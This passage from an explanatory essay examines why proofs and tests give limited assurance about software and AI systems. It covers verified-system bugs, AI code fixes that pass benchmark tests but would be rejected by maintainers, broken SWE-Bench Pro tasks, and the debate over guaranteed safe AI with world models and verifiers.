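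The limits apply only to the exact prompt tested, and not even to a version with a comma moved. Nazeri and colleagues plan to extend the method to distributions of prompts. For now, a retailer with access to the model's probabilities could use the method to investigate a particular suspicious message, but not to certify the assistant.

### From the specification to the world

Even a proof for every input is about the specification and a mathematical description of the system, which can be far from practice. The disproof of the Hirsch conjecture, for example, is correct but applies to a simplified version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems such as scheduling deliveries. In textbooks, the method walks along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner, and the disproof means that no version of this walk can be fast in the worst case. Huiberts nevertheless considers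 the practical relevance limited. Real software doesn't stay exactly on the corners, and one of its tricks, which shifts the sides of the polytope slightly, provably avoids the problem.

Computer scientists have seen the same gap in verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that other researchers had proved correct. Distributed systems are programs that run on several computers at once and have to keep their data consistent, and some of the bugs could crash servers or cause wrong results. Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

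They found no mistakes in the verified protocols, which is strong evidence that the proofs worked. But each proof relied on assumptions, such as how the operating system handles files, and some of these were false. People who use verified software still need to test it, especially where the verified part interacts with the rest of the system.

### Code that passes its tests

Most AI-written code is tested but not proven correct. Tests are fallible, and they are often the closest thing the code has to a written specification.

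*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, measured how often AI-written fixes that pass a benchmark's tests are good enough for a project to accept. Four maintainers of three of the software projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of these, so METR adjusted the AI results for the reviewers' strictness. After the adjustment, the reviewers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests.

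Some fixes were rejected because they didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, even though they had passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. More tests of the same kind would help catch incorrect code but not bad style.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may be lower for current models.

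Weak tests also affect SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to that benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, in which AI agents and experienced engineers examined tasks flagged by an automatic filter. The engineers judged 34.1% of all the tasks broken, compared with 27.4% in the AI-assisted review. The largest disagreement was over tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

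The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If so, the best model passed the tests on broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Its fixes for those tasks may be correct, but passing the tests is poor evidence that they are. OpenAI no longer recommends using SWE-Bench Pro.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

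Some researchers think AI developers should aim for guarantees about results in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

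For the refund assistant, the world model would describe how customers, couriers and fraudsters behave and how they respond to the assistant's decisions. The specification might be that the chance of losing more than \$100,000 to fraud in a year is below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the assistant meets this specification, either alone or with a checker that blocks some of its decisions.

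The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model's estimate of any event's probability is off by at most $\delta$. Then

$$\Pr_{\text{world}}(\text{harm}) \;\le\; \Pr_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) + \delta.$$

If the verifier proves that the chance of harm in the model is one in a million, but errors in the model could make that figure wrong by one percentage point, the real chance could be just over 1%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the model, so a better proof would not reduce it.

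The main objection to the plan is that proofs are about symbols in a model, so they can give strong guarantees about the physical world only if the model is accurate. Andrew Dickson makes this argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). The threats that people most want to rule out, such as an engineered disease or the manipulation of voters, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. The specification is also a problem, because "harm" has no agreed mathematical definition.

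If the world model is learned from data, testing it on fixed data raises the same difficulties as testing the AI system. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review research on such models in *Towards Safe World Models* and conclude that accurate predictions alone don't show that a system using them is safe. A planner that looks for the best action tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. It can therefore lead the system to the model's worst errors, much as an attacker would. In their example, a robot's model loses track of an obstacle that is out of sight and predicts a clear path, and the robot takes it. A model that is wrong about one situation in a thousand could be wrong about most of the situations the planner chooses.

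Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. Where people are unsure how something behaves, the model can allow a range of possibilities, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Engineers already do this when they design a bridge for the strongest wind they consider plausible. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a safe fallback if events don't match the model. And a system with a narrow job needs a model of only a small part of the world.

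These are good replies for narrow physical tasks. But caution limits what can be proved. In the interval example, the first range was correct but too wide to prove anything. Similarly, if its model allows customers to do anything, the retailer can prove very little about fraud beyond the cap already built into its payment system. Monitoring helps only if somebody notices the departure before the damage is done, which is easier with a drifting aircraft than with an engineered disease.

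The British research agency ARIA has backed this approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Since 2024, the clearest progress has been in verifiers and in the languages for writing specifications. AI systems can now write long proofs that pass Lean's checks, so proofs that once seemed too laborious may become practical. Developers also used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to build a neural network verifier, vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, where it settled 3,108 problems. None of its answers counted as incorrect, but that result covers only a fixed set of problems and doesn't prove the tool is sound. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that involve several networks at once, which the old one could not.

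World models are less developed, though small examples of the whole plan exist. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of competition problems in which the task is to prove that a neural network controller keeps a four-rotor drone stable within a certain region. The world model is a small neural network trained to approximate how the drone moves in two dimensions. The controller, world model and stability condition together have only 275 parameters. A successful proof applies to this approximation, so engineers would still have to show how closely it matches a real drone flying in three dimensions, with wind. For the refund assistant, the world model would have to predict which customers lie about broken kettles, and the retailer would have to build it largely from its archive of past requests.
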